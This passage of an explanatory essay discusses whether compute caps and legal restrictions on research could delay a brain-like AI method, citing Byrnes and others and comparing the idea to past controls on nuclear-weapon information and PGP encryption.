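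Limits on compute would still help if the first version of the method were inefficient. If it needed 1,000 times more compute than Byrnes expects, as Greenblatt thinks it might, the training run would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above even the European threshold. A cap would then stop most people from using the method until somebody made it more efficient. It would also limit how many copies anyone could run, though by Barnett's figures researchers could keep looking for better methods.

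### Restricting the research

Some people who worry about this want to restrict research as well as chips. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to publish research on more powerful and efficient AI techniques. The draft treaty would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits on compute harder to enforce. Such rules could help even if some people ignored them, because most researchers don't want to break the law. If the missing program depends on many people reading one another's papers, as Byrnes expects, fewer papers would probably delay it.

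Byrnes would also like AI of this kind to arrive later, but he thinks regulation of research on small models is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time, even if it were a good idea. He also thinks regulators would have trouble recognizing dangerous work. Many people trying to replace language models with something more powerful describe their research with words like "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability", which sound like safety. He believes most of them are sincere. They can also present themselves as allies of the campaigners who want to pause AI, because both groups criticize language models.

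Governments have tried to control short pieces of technical information before, with mixed results. Since 1946, the US government has treated most information about designing nuclear weapons as secret, even when a private citizen works it out. In 1979 a court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had put together from interviews and public sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. Few countries have built hydrogen bombs since then, largely because the materials are so hard to get, a barrier that wouldn't apply to a cheap learning method.

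Encryption is a closer comparison, because anyone with a computer could use it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that let ordinary people send messages that governments couldn't read. American export law treated such software as a weapon, and prosecutors investigated him for about three years after PGP spread abroad. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, because exporting a book was legal. The government dropped the case in 1996 and lifted most of the export rules a few years later.

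Secrecy can also reveal what it is meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project. A ban on one kind of AI research might give the same hint to people in countries that hadn't signed the treaty, and a detailed list of forbidden topics would give them a clearer one.

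None of these cases involved something that could act on its own. A government that fails to contain an encryption program can adapt to everyone having it, as the United States did. If a leaked method could produce a superintelligence within weeks, there might be no time to adapt. That's why Byrnes puts most of his hope in working out how to make a brain-like AI safe long before anyone knows how to build one.
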